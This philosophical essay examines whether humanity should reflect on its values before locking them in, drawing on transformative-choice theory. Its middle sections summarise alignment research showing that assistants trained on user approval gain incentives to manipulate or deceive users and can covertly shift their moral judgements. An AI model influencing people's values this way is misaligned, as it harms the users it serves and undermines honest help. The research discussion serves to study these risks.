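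Someone who endorses an extrapolation of their values is in a worse position than Jane, Callard's music student. Jane also trusts a process whose result she can't fully foresee, but she has some idea of what is good about music, and she can stop whenever she likes. The person endorsing the extrapolation has an opinion about what makes thinking go well, but no idea what they will come to value. That opinion might justify a good deal of exploration, but it is a weaker reason to let the process reshape the universe before anyone has looked at what it recommends.

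Inspecting the result may not be much of a safeguard either, because people have to judge it by some set of values. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that humanity could commit now to the values of 2026, since a future that people today would actively hate has probably been taken over by an all-consuming ideology. He conceded that past civilisations with the same rule would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

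MacAskill offers a better argument for endorsing a process. Those who hold slightly mistaken moral beliefs will probably try to preserve them, whereas those who reason about morality in a slightly mistaken way may notice their errors and correct them. A good enough process should therefore be easier to arrive at than a good enough set of values. For an anti-realist, though, something can only be an error by the standards of the process or of the person judging it.

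### When a whole society changes

The argument so far has treated humanity as one person making a decision. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, defend part of this comparison. They accept that groups may not be conscious in the way individuals are, but argue that groups can still have beliefs, values and preferences in the relevant sense. A group can form these directly, by endorsing a statement of what it stands for, or indirectly, by acting in ways that make sense only if it has certain priorities. A company that hires someone new, or a country that opens its borders, may come to want things its members could not have predicted, and may then judge the decision differently than before.

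The comparison works better for changes in values than for epistemic transformation. If a country is not conscious, it cannot learn what opening its borders is like. Its citizens may each learn what it is like to live there afterwards, but they will learn different things. A society can still face the practical side of the problem, because its members have to choose without being able to imagine the resulting society, and their choice may change the values they later use to judge it.

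The long reflection would itself be a value change that people could not evaluate in advance. Hanson predicts that people would come to see a static world of discussion as ideal. If so, their values would change because of how they had decided to examine them. Ord's looser version would also have effects, and these are no easier to predict.

A society might try to learn more by first reflecting for a limited time, perhaps by holding back superintelligence for ten years and then taking stock. Sebo and Paul discuss similar trials for individuals, such as a summer internship in finance, and point out that a trial that teaches a person a lot about the new life may already be changing her preferences, while one that leaves her unchanged may not teach her much. A ten-year delay would have the same problem, although it would be much easier to reverse than a thousand-year one.

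People would probably rely on AI advisers to help them reflect, and the advisers' character could affect what people conclude. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2026 that a handful of AI companies are deciding how their systems use their discretion, and that only a few people have primary responsibility for this even at the leading companies. He wants AI systems to be morally uncertain and to care about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. In his essay for Forethought, he says companies probably won't build such systems because they want products that make predictable moral judgements, stick to the status quo and avoid controversy. If he is right, AI advisers may nudge people towards the values they already have, even if nobody has decided to lock those values in.

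## Which of a person's changing values an AI system should serve

If AI advisers nudge people towards the values they already have, as MacAskill fears, then the companies that built them have in effect decided which of a person's values to serve. Builders of ordinary AI assistants face the same decision. They train assistants to satisfy people's preferences, but preferences change, and talking to an assistant can also change them.

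*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If it obeys, it breaks her earlier instruction, and if it refuses, it overrules her present wishes. The wife of Parfit's Russian faced a similar problem, but she had not caused her husband to lose his ideals, whereas the assistant may well have caused Alice's change of mind. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat vegetables, because she would then be truly satisfied even while eating badly.

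The assistant needs a rule for which of Alice's preferences count. Even if its makers never discussed such a rule, whatever they train it to maximise will contain one.

### A reward function that can change

Engineers often train an AI system with a reward function, which gives a score to each thing the system might do. The system learns to act to earn the highest total score. In the standard mathematical model, called a Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. The reward function scores each of these steps and never changes.

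Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would score an action. Because each action can change the person as well as the world, the same step can have several scores, and the model has no rule for which of them to add up. Somebody has to choose, unless one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

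Their main example is a man called Bob. At first he scores being shown a conspiracy post at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further post at 100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original values. Suppose that he always scores being shown nothing at 0, and that the system could show him three conspiracy posts in a row.

| Scored by | First post | Second post | Third post | Total |
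|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values Bob has at the time | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The values Bob has at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| The values Bob had at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |

A system that uses the top row will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the third post brings that row's total above zero. A system that uses the middle row would do so even if it could show him only one post, because it applies his values only after he has changed. Only a system that uses the bottom row will leave him alone.

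A system that plans further ahead has more reason to accept an initial loss from changing someone. Suppose it loses 1,000 points by changing a person, then gains 1 point at every later step. It will change her if it plans 2,000 steps ahead, but not if it plans only 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. A system that scores each moment by the values the person holds at the time will have an incentive to change her if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run.

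The numbers don't show whether the change is bad. The table would be the same if the conspiracy posts were string quartets and Bob couldn't stand chamber music until he had heard some. In that case, many people would want the system to play him the first quartet. Carroll and colleagues accept that retelling a story in this way can reverse our intuitions, so we may not be able to find the right objective from the mathematics alone.

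### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a designer. Two of them, the top two rows of Bob's table, count a person's new values as soon as she has them. "Real-time reward" scores each moment by the values of the person living through it, which seems respectful. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to using it. "Final reward" scores everything by the values she has at the end, on the grounds that people often judge best in hindsight. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, resembles this objective and can reward a chatbot for flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Both objectives allow a system to raise its score by making a person easier to please. Final reward also gives no weight to her earlier objections, even though her approval at the end may be a product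 of the change.

Two other objectives hold one set of values fixed. One, "initial reward," uses the values the person started with, so a system gains nothing by talking her into new ones. This protects Bob only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will try to convert him back. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial values might also encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned.

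Initial reward can even lead a system to change the values it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy and he will hate it once he becomes one. The system will push him into poetry and keep him there, even as he rates his life at −10 at every step. "Privileged reward" instead uses whichever set of values the designers consider correct, such as the ones Yudkowsky hoped to extrapolate. It works well if they choose correctly, but it doesn't help them choose, and it can fail in the same way as initial reward does in Derek's case.

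A designer could also ask how the person would have developed without the system. "Natural shifts reward" uses the values she would have come to have on her own, so it leaves room for growth. But it gives a system no reason to help her become wiser than she would have been anyway, and if she would have become a gambling addict, the system would serve the values she would have had as an addict. The stricter "constrained real-time reward" lets the system satisfy her values as she goes along, but only in ways that leave their development exactly as it would have been without the system. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the system could meet this condition only by doing nothing. A literature tutor could hardly meet it while trying to get pupils to love books.

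"Myopic reward" makes the system consider only its next step, so it can't plan to change someone for the sake of later rewards. Such a system would not show Bob his first conspiracy post. But it can still influence people harmfully when the reward is immediate. For example, it will keep serving clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring recommendation systems that plan further ahead, although longer planning also increases the incentive to change people.

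The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), requires unanimity. A system may take only courses of action that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these, it must choose one that no other permitted course could improve on under some of those reward functions without scoring worse under others. The system may then influence her, but only in ways that all her possible selves would accept. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the system from ever getting the man who hates chamber music to hear a quartet, because his present self has a veto.

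All eight comparisons assume that the designers know every reward function the person might have and exactly what would cause each one. The difficulty would therefore remain even if people could easily predict their later values, as it did for the woman whose two-row table was completely filled in. The model also can't directly express meta-preferences. Bob can score a conspiracy post but not the prospect of being turned into someone who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a better model would let people score changes from one reward function to another. A person could then welcome changes caused by good arguments and reject those caused by flattery, though different selves might still disagree about which was which.

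### What has followed since 2024

Researchers soon found the predicted incentive in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which language models trained to win approval from users learned to manipulate them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more approval than average, as one would expect if approval is a poor guide to whether an assistant is helping.

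Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of Claude actually distorting someone's value judgements, but they caution that this does not show it never happens. Their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed thoroughly would see nothing to complain about.

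Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the unanimity rule would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five limits:

- It must not set her short-term wants too much at odds with her deeper values.
- She must be able to endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It must not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
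- It must not make her factual errors worse.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Bob would pass the second test, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he is happy to have become one. The fourth limit would probably rule out his case, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but it would not rule out a change that involved only values. The third limit therefore has to provide much of the protection, and it depends heavily on the baseline. It would let an assistant change a pupil about as much as a tutor would if the baseline is a good human tutor, but hardly at all if the baseline is no intervention. Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing a baseline is a moral choice, and that no intervention is a poor baseline for people with addictions.

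The opposite danger is that assistants will hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study it with a mathematical model of people who each have a personal assistant. Conditions in society change, and people's values gradually adapt to them. Meanwhile each assistant keeps a running record of its user's values and pulls her towards that record, which is always somewhat out of date. For a single user in steadily changing conditions, the number of steps by which her values trail behind is

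(α + λ) / (λ*w*),

where *w* is how fast she adapts, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast it updates its record. With the model's default value of 0.05 for *w*, a user whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. If the assistant updates five times as fast, so that λ is 0.5, she is only 24 steps behind.

This shows how an assistant could slow moral change without anyone intending it to. It doesn't show that the delay would be harmful, because Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that people do better the closer their values are to the ones that suit their society. By that measure, a woman who kept objecting as her country became crueller would be badly adapted. They say that they aren't prescribing ethics and that resistance can be morally necessary. Their results come from equations and simulations, and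 nobody has yet measured such a delay in real users.

### Whether an unstable answer is a changed value

To keep up with someone's values, an assistant has to recognise when they have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral judgements are over about two weeks. Participants read about pairs of imaginary patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

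On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (rank correlation −0.12).

These shifts made it harder to train AI systems on the answers. The researchers compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unsteady with 147 people for whom both were steady. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group when the researchers trained a separate model for each person, and 5 points higher when they trained one language model on everyone's pooled answers. The unsteady group's personal models also became less accurate over time in three of four tests.

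Careless answers are also hard to predict, so the higher error rates do not show that anyone's values had changed. Someone who answers the same question differently twice in one sitting has more likely lost concentration than changed their view of justice. The rise in error across sessions is better evidence of a real shift, since carelessness alone would make answers equally hard to predict in the first and last sessions, unless people became more careless.

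Even a clear trend can have two explanations. The steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case a system should follow their earlier answers, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should follow the later ones. Their choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. That should help, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. Two weeks of answers about imaginary cases also provide little evidence about the kind of change that comes with having a first child.

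### New values and better information

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that it is unrealistic to hope that people have fixed underlying values, which a good enough system could discover and then serve forever. People have limited minds and the world is open-ended, so they can't have represented in advance everything they will come across. Sooner or later they meet something new to them, about which they have no attitude. To form one, they must acquire a new value or develop an old one.

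A critic could reply that the person had the new value all along and only lacked an occasion to show it. But then she would already need some concept of everything she will ever care about, which seems too much for a limited mind. Ammann adds that a value has really changed only if it could have developed differently. Her example is Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also forbids misleading people in other ways. Clara could instead have come to care about whether people are honest gladly or only out of duty. Both are reasonable ways to develop her original value.

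The argument is stronger when a person's existing values could be extended to a new case in several ways than when they already settle it. Somebody who cares about her health can form a view of a new medicine without acquiring any new value. But a woman who cares about other people, and has never thought about digital minds that can copy themselves, might extend her concern to them or withhold it, and either would be consistent with her earlier values. An assistant that knew her present values perfectly would still not know which attitude to serve.

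A popular remedy is to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works well when she has only made a mistake, such as ordering a salad that is less healthy than she thinks. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it gives no guidance when her values change, because the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones. For the woman who might lose a leg, correcting her factual mistakes closed only part of the gap between her rating and the amputees', because the amputees also cared less about sport than she did.

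Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also wary of combining the preferences of a person's different selves, as Pettigrew's weighted average does. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We already judge human professionals in roughly this way. A music teacher may try to make a pupil love string quartets, but a financial adviser should not try to convert clients to his religion. With such standards, we could distinguish the quartets from the conspiracy posts, which we could not do with the numbers in Bob's table. But the people negotiating the standards would rely on their present values, and people who had lived with the assistants for twenty years might want different ones.

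### Reflecting with an AI adviser

A chatbot can influence moral judgements quite quickly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

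When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they had not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

The study was small, and only 26 people contributed to the comparison for stricter views. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Some participants may simply have applied their existing values after hearing a good argument about the case. Still, the same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on the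 chatbot's instructions.

Most advisers will have no secret instructions, but the objective their makers train them on can affect where a person's reflection ends up. Suppose a woman spends a year discussing with an AI adviser how much she owes to strangers. An adviser trained to win her approval at the end may lead her to whichever view she will find most comfortable. One that serves her initial values may keep bringing her back to the view she started with. One that follows the unanimity rule would have to hold back any argument that might lead her to a view her present self would hate, even a good one.

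Researchers could measure this influence by giving similar groups of people advisers trained on different objectives and comparing the groups' conclusions after a year. If the groups reached very different conclusions, at least some of those conclusions would have come from the advisers. Agreement would be more reassuring, but advisers that shared a bias could still have changed people's values in the same direction.

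## Whether unforeseeable value change strengthens or weakens the case for reflection first

Even with perfectly unbiased AI advisers, a society that reflected on its values for centuries would probably end up with values that nobody holds today. Its members could not judge those values before they began, and afterwards they would judge them by new standards. A long reflection is thus a transformative choice, like having a first child. Because humanity knows so little about the values it might come to hold, some people will conclude that it should reflect before making anything permanent, but the same ignorance could be a reason to distrust reflection.

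In working notes, Catherine Brewer is drawn to both views. Brewer thinks moral progress so far has been good and expects further change to be good too, but might still turn down a chance to acquire those later values instantly. This reluctance may just be a bad intuition. Brewer also points out that slow change is generally better than fast change, and that a person can think value change is usually good without wanting to submit to a particular process.

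### Why ignorance is a reason to wait

People who cannot judge a set of values have a reason not to make it permanent, and much the same reason not to rule it out permanently. Fixing today's values would rule out every alternative at once. If the governors of a European city in 1600 had been able to fix their moral views permanently, they would have ruled out a society in which women practise law and people of different faiths marry, without knowing what it is like to live in one. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, and that committing ourselves to one vision of them now would be a great mistake.

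Even someone who thinks most unfamiliar values would be worse than ours can accept this argument for keeping the choice open, provided that people will know more later and will still be able to say no.

Experience could supply some of the knowledge that reflection cannot. Suppose chemists invent a drug that removes jealousy. Nobody can say beforehand whether love would feel the same without jealousy, but a few hundred couples who took the drug for a year would find out, and everyone else could ask them. Only the first couples would have to choose with nobody to ask. By moving in small, reversible steps, a society could learn about ways of life that its members could not have imagined accurately.

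Reflection would still teach people only about the paths that somebody took. Sebo and Paul point out that a person never fully overcomes her ignorance, because she learns what the future she chose is worth to her but not what the others would have been worth. If everybody joined a thousand-year reflection, nobody could report what it was like to keep the old values.

### Why reflecting is not a pause

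People's values would change even while they waited and reflected. Those born during a long reflection would grow up in a society that revolved around moral argument, relied on AI advisers and did without certain technologies, and that life would shape what they cared about. Refusing to reflect would not preserve a familiar way of life either, since nobody has ever lived under values that could not change. The choice therefore includes no familiar option, which makes it what Capps calls a transformative selection.

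Reflection could take people a long way from where they started, and from each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares it to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but after 100 miles even a one-degree difference in direction will put them about 1.7 miles apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people have done very little moral reflection so far, so present agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after reflecting much more.

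Some of that agreement also has causes that may not last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can agree to pursue them. Once everyone has plenty of both, those who care most about pleasure may want very different lives from those who care most about satisfying preferences. People also conform under pressure. The US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

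Past moral progress doesn't show where reflection would lead, either. Even if that progress is real, and doesn't just look like progress by the values it produced, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the same causes would be enough to continue it. Mistreated groups have often won better treatment by speaking up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain.

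Some people would also refuse to act on the conclusions of their own reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying her partner a birthday present. She suspects that after years of ethical reflection she would spend the money differently, because she could no longer justify caring more about her partner than about anyone else. Most people in her position would presumably still buy the present, trusting the love they feel now over a conclusion they have not reached.

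### Three ways to score the same choice

Whether the prospect of value change counts for or against reflecting first depends on which values are used to score the options. In the option-value example, fixing today's values scored 60 and waiting scored 90, based on the values people would hold after reflecting.

Now let today's values set the scores. Fixing them is sure to produce the future that people want now, so it scores 100. If people wait, reflection is equally likely to lead back to today's values, for a score of 100, or away from them, for a score of 20. With the same cost of 10 for the delay, waiting is worth

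0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 50.

A third possible judge is a population that approves of whatever formed it, as the body snatchers did. If a government fixed today's values, these people would grow up with those values, approve of them, and score the result at 100. If it waited, they would approve just as much of the values that reflection produced. Their only objection would be the delay, so they would score waiting at 90.

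| Scored by | Fix today's values now | Reflect first |
|---|---|---|
| The values people would hold after reflecting | 60 | 90 |
| The values people hold today | 100 | 50 |
| People who approve of whatever formed them | 100 | 90 |

The bottom row deserves little weight, because people who approve of whatever formed them would also give a score of 100 to any other set of values, however cruel, if someone had locked it in immediately.

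In the other two rows, the more people expect reflection to change them, the stronger the case for reflection is by reflected values and the weaker it is by present values. Suppose there is one chance in five that reflection would endorse today's values. The score for fixing them now falls to 36 by reflected values while the score for waiting stays at 90, so the advantage of waiting grows from 30 points to 54. The score for waiting falls to 26 by present values while the score for fixing stays at 100, so the advantage of fixing grows from 50 points to 74.

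Someone who judges by her present values can still choose to wait if those values include a wish to grow. If she thinks the odds are even that reflection would lead her back to her present values, that wish must be worth more than 50 points to her, or half the value of a future lived entirely by those values. If she is 90 per cent sure that it would, the wish must be worth more than 18 points. When outcomes were scored by her reflected values, the same woman needed to value growth at only a little over 2 points.

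All this assumes that people today would score a future guided by changed values at 20. If they would score it at *x* instead, waiting is worth 40 + 0.5*x*, and the wish for growth has to be worth more than 60 − 0.5*x*. That is 20 points if *x* is 80, and 110 if *x* is −100. If people could foresee how reflection would change them, they could estimate *x*. Since they can't, they lack the most important number, as Paul's prospective parent does.

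### Why no single judge can appreciate every life

A judge who knew both today's values and the reflected ones from the inside might spare a person from having to choose between them. Some philosophers have defined a person's good in terms of such a judge. On a full information account, a person's good is more or less what she would choose for her own life if her intellect and imagination gave her a complete grasp of her situation and the lives open to her (Norlin 1995). Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Connie Rosati published a similar criticism a few months later, and Norlin's 1995 piece is a review of it.

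Rosati considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life would develop some of a person's sensibilities and stifle others, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over another flavour leaves her tastes as they were. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises Rosati and Sobel's shared point that a judge comparing how different people would experience the same event would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time.

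The judge could instead try the lives one after another. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern about Sobel's argument, distinguishes two versions of this. If she remembers her earlier lives, she will not experience the later ones as someone who had known nothing else would. If she forgets each life before she starts the next, her verdicts may contradict one another, and she will need a further standard to combine them. Studying records of the lives would not be enough either. According to Villiger, Sobel noticed that some experiences reveal the importance of facts that a person already knew vividly but had not responded to.

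If Rosati and Sobel are right, the people at the end of a long reflection might know far more than we do and still be unable to appreciate what we care about. They would therefore not be impartial judges between our values and theirs.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown that such a judge is impossible, only that one is very hard to imagine. Rosati's arguments also do not address the more modest idea of a judge who knows everything she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* surveys others who reply that the judge may make mistakes, that a rough ranking is good enough, or that some pairs of lives have no ranking. These replies are convincing for fairly similar lives. They give us some reason to listen to people who have reflected for longer than we have, but no reason to treat their preferences as final.

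Shemmer describes a case that shows why we might not. A fully informed version of you undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require. She would like you to convert too, but from your point of view converting would be unreasonable. Shemmer considers a rule under which she should give you only advice that you could in principle reasonably accept. You need not understand the justification yourself, as long as somebody you have good reason to trust could. Shemmer does not think this rule makes the theory succeed, because what the theory then counts as good for a person falls short of what we ordinarily mean. But a society could use a similar rule as a safeguard, and act on a conclusion only if people who had not been through the whole reflection, or others they trusted, could follow the case for it. The drawback is that the society would sometimes reject an improvement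 that nobody could explain.

### Whether there is a moral truth to find

If moral truths exist and careful reflection tends to find them, people have a good reason to score their options by the values they would hold after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two kinds of motive. One person wants to help the poor and happens to think that this is best. Another wants to do what is best, and would stop helping the poor if she learned that something else was better. The second person's present values already commit her to following the truth over her current opinions, so if she trusts reflection to find it, she will score the options as 60 and 90 and choose to wait.

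Even then, people might not act on what they found. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct moral view could be too alien to motivate them. Someone with only the first kind of motive may not care what the truth is.

Anti-realists have more difficulty explaining why reflected values should count for more than present ones. David Enoch notes that changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no repair could make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if our attitudes determine what is valuable, it is unclear why improved attitudes should have more authority than the ones we have. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information is still useful because it tells people what their options would really be like. It makes sense for someone testing which ice cream she likes best to clear her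 palate between flavours, even though only her liking determines the answer.

This is a good reply for choices that don't change a person's tastes, but a long reflection might replace them. If a woman drops a belief about animals because she has learned how they live, then by Sobel's reasoning her later opinion has more authority. But if she comes to care about different things altogether, she has not learned more about what she liked before. Anti-realists therefore have a strong reason to correct factual mistakes before making anything permanent, and a weaker one to follow reflection wherever it leads.

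Researchers could test whether careful reflection brings people from different starting points closer together, though no experiment could show directly whether moral truths exist. They could recruit groups from several moral traditions, prevent them from communicating, give them the same facts and arguments in different orders, and compare their opinions every few years. If the groups' views converged, a moral truth could explain this, but so could a shared human psychology. If their views kept diverging after they had settled their factual disagreements, that would support Gloor's view that many people's idealised values are partly undefined. Moorhouse and MacAskill's walk analogy suggests that such a study would have to last a long time, because the groups might still be near the start of their reflection.

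### Making posthumans in order to judge them

The philosopher David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) defines posthumans, roughly, as descendants of human beings or of human technology that have become able, through technical change, to live independently of human society. They might be altered people, artificial intelligences or something nobody has thought of. Since our technology may produce them, we seem obliged to consider whether their existence would be good. But their experiences and ways of thinking might be so unlike ours that we could not judge this.

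Roden expects that nobody could work out the morally important features of posthuman life from the conditions that led to it. He thinks the only way to discover them would be to let the process run and see what emerged. He argues that if we have an interest in judging posthumans, then we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

Roden disagrees with the common objection that it is reckless to create something that may do great harm in order to find out whether it will. He argues that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including a decision to give a technology up. A more sensible rule would require some evidence of danger before forbidding a technology, and he thinks such evidence will appear only when people are already on the verge of creating posthumans. He compares our position to that of nineteenth-century forecasters,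 who could not have foreseen modern computer programming in the work of logicians such as Frege and Boole.

His argument shows that we have a reason to create posthumans, but not that it outweighs the reasons against. He defines posthumans as no longer depending on human society. If they turned out miserable or hostile, humans might have no way to help or stop them, and so would learn this too late to act on it. It is also unclear who would judge the result, since the humans who stayed behind might not understand what they saw, and those who had become posthuman would judge it by their new values.

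Roden is more persuasive about partial changes. He says that the separation might happen gradually, and that some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways. They could interpret between the two sides, and might be the trusted intermediaries that Shemmer's rule requires. This supports creating beings slightly different from us and then stopping to listen to them, but it doesn't support Roden's much stronger conclusion.

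### Values that capture whoever considers them

Reflection also carries a risk that depends little on how strange the new values are. Some value systems may be so appealing that most people who consider them seriously will adopt them for good. The most appealing values are not always the best ones, because a doctrine can also spread by flattering its followers or forbidding them to listen to critics. At present, followers often listen to the critics anyway. If people could edit their own beliefs, they might make their obedience permanent. Someone with powerful AI could also search for the most infectious doctrine by testing thousands on simulated people.

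A society that wants to find better values therefore has to take some risk. Suppose that each unfamiliar value system has a 5 per cent chance of being much better than today's values, and a 1 per cent chance of being a bad one that would capture the society. If people consider ten systems, the chance of meeting at least one better system is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the chance of capture is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If they consider 100, those chances rise to about 99 and 63 per cent. In the option-value example, waiting was better than fixing today's values only if the chance that something would corrupt the reflection was below 37.5 per cent. Here, the society would pass that limit at the 47th value system.

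People could protect themselves by considering only doctrines that require their followers to keep listening to other views. This would exclude the crudest traps, but a subtler doctrine might encourage open-mindedness while making every rival look ridiculous. People could also check whether those who adopt a view can later change their minds, but good views can fail that test, since someone who has come to see that slavery is wrong is unlikely to change back. Perhaps AI systems could one day examine a person's brain and detect whether she had followed an argument or something had exploited a weakness in her thinking. Their designers would first have to decide which ways of becoming convinced are legitimate, and people disagree about that too.

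Nobody knows how large this danger is. Researchers could begin to measure it in subjects where they can check the answers, such as arithmetic or history, by having AI systems produce the most persuasive arguments they can for true and false claims. If people accepted the false claims nearly as often as the true ones, even with plenty of time and good advice, there would be little reason to expect the most persuasive values to be good.

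### Whether people can undo early steps

Someone who judges by present values has much less reason to fear reflection if people can reverse its effects. Suppose that whenever reflection leads away from today's values, there is a chance *u* that people will restore them. By present values, waiting is then worth 50 + 40*u*. If *u* is 0, waiting is worth the original 50, and the wish for growth has to be worth more than 50 points to justify it. If *u* is 1, waiting is worth 90, so a wish worth just over 10 points is enough.

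The chance of restoring the old values depends on people's wishes as well as on technology. The couples who took the drug against jealousy might refuse to have their jealousy back. They could promise beforehand to return to it, but then someone might have to hold them to that promise, as the Russian asked his wife to do. A drug that wears off by itself would be better. After the year, they would have their old standards again and remember how they had lived without jealousy.

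Their reports would be about the best evidence a defender of present values could hope for. They would also give Blackford's reviews after each step more reliable evidence than the opinions of people whom the step had just changed. Researchers could ask the same questions of a comparison group that never took the drug, to distinguish the drug's lasting effects from ordinary changes over a year. If the volunteers' values didn't return to normal, that would show that the step was not fully reversible.

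Rosati and Sobel's argument limits what the volunteers could tell us. A man whose jealousy has returned may remember being calm when his wife had dinner with an old boyfriend, but no longer be able to appreciate what was good about that calm. Keeping a diary during the year could partly make up for this. Also, the effects of many of the steps that worry people most cannot wear off, because those steps involve building something that will resist removal or bringing up children in a new way.

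### Whether some people can change while others do not

As Sebo and Paul warned, a trial that teaches a person a lot may also change her. A population can avoid this problem better than an individual can, because some of its members can change while the rest keep their old standards and ask those who changed what the new life is like.

Even people who would rather fix today's values than wait could have a reason to allow such a trial. Suppose that it costs 2 points by their present values. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that it will reveal an improvement worth 30 points by those same values, such as a cure for loneliness that nobody had thought of. Running the trial and then fixing their values, with the improvement if they find one, is worth

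100 − 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 101,

which is slightly better than fixing them at once. Separate groups would also reduce the danger of capture. If 100 isolated communities each considered one unfamiliar value system, a bad one would capture about one of them on average, and the others would have a chance to see what had happened to it.

All this depends on the trial staying small. A captured community might try to convert its neighbours. If a drug made people far better at their jobs, their colleagues might have to take it too. Some decisions cannot be tried by a few people on everyone else's behalf. For example, a superintelligence built by one country would affect everyone.

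To find out how serious these problems are, researchers could follow the volunteers' friends and colleagues as well as the volunteers in a trial. They could record whether these people begin to change their own values, and whether those who refuse the change lose income or influence. Historians could look at communities that rejected a technology their neighbours had adopted, and count how many kept rejecting it. If most gave in within a generation, a small trial would still make the decision for everybody, but more slowly.

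### What the theories of rational choice imply

On Paul's view, humanity cannot rationally choose a long reflection by estimating how good life would be afterward. It could choose reflection because it wants to discover what it would become, but that desire would give it no reason to prefer one way of reflecting to another. Ullmann-Margalit would call the decision a case of opting and would advise people to make the change as small and reversible as they can.

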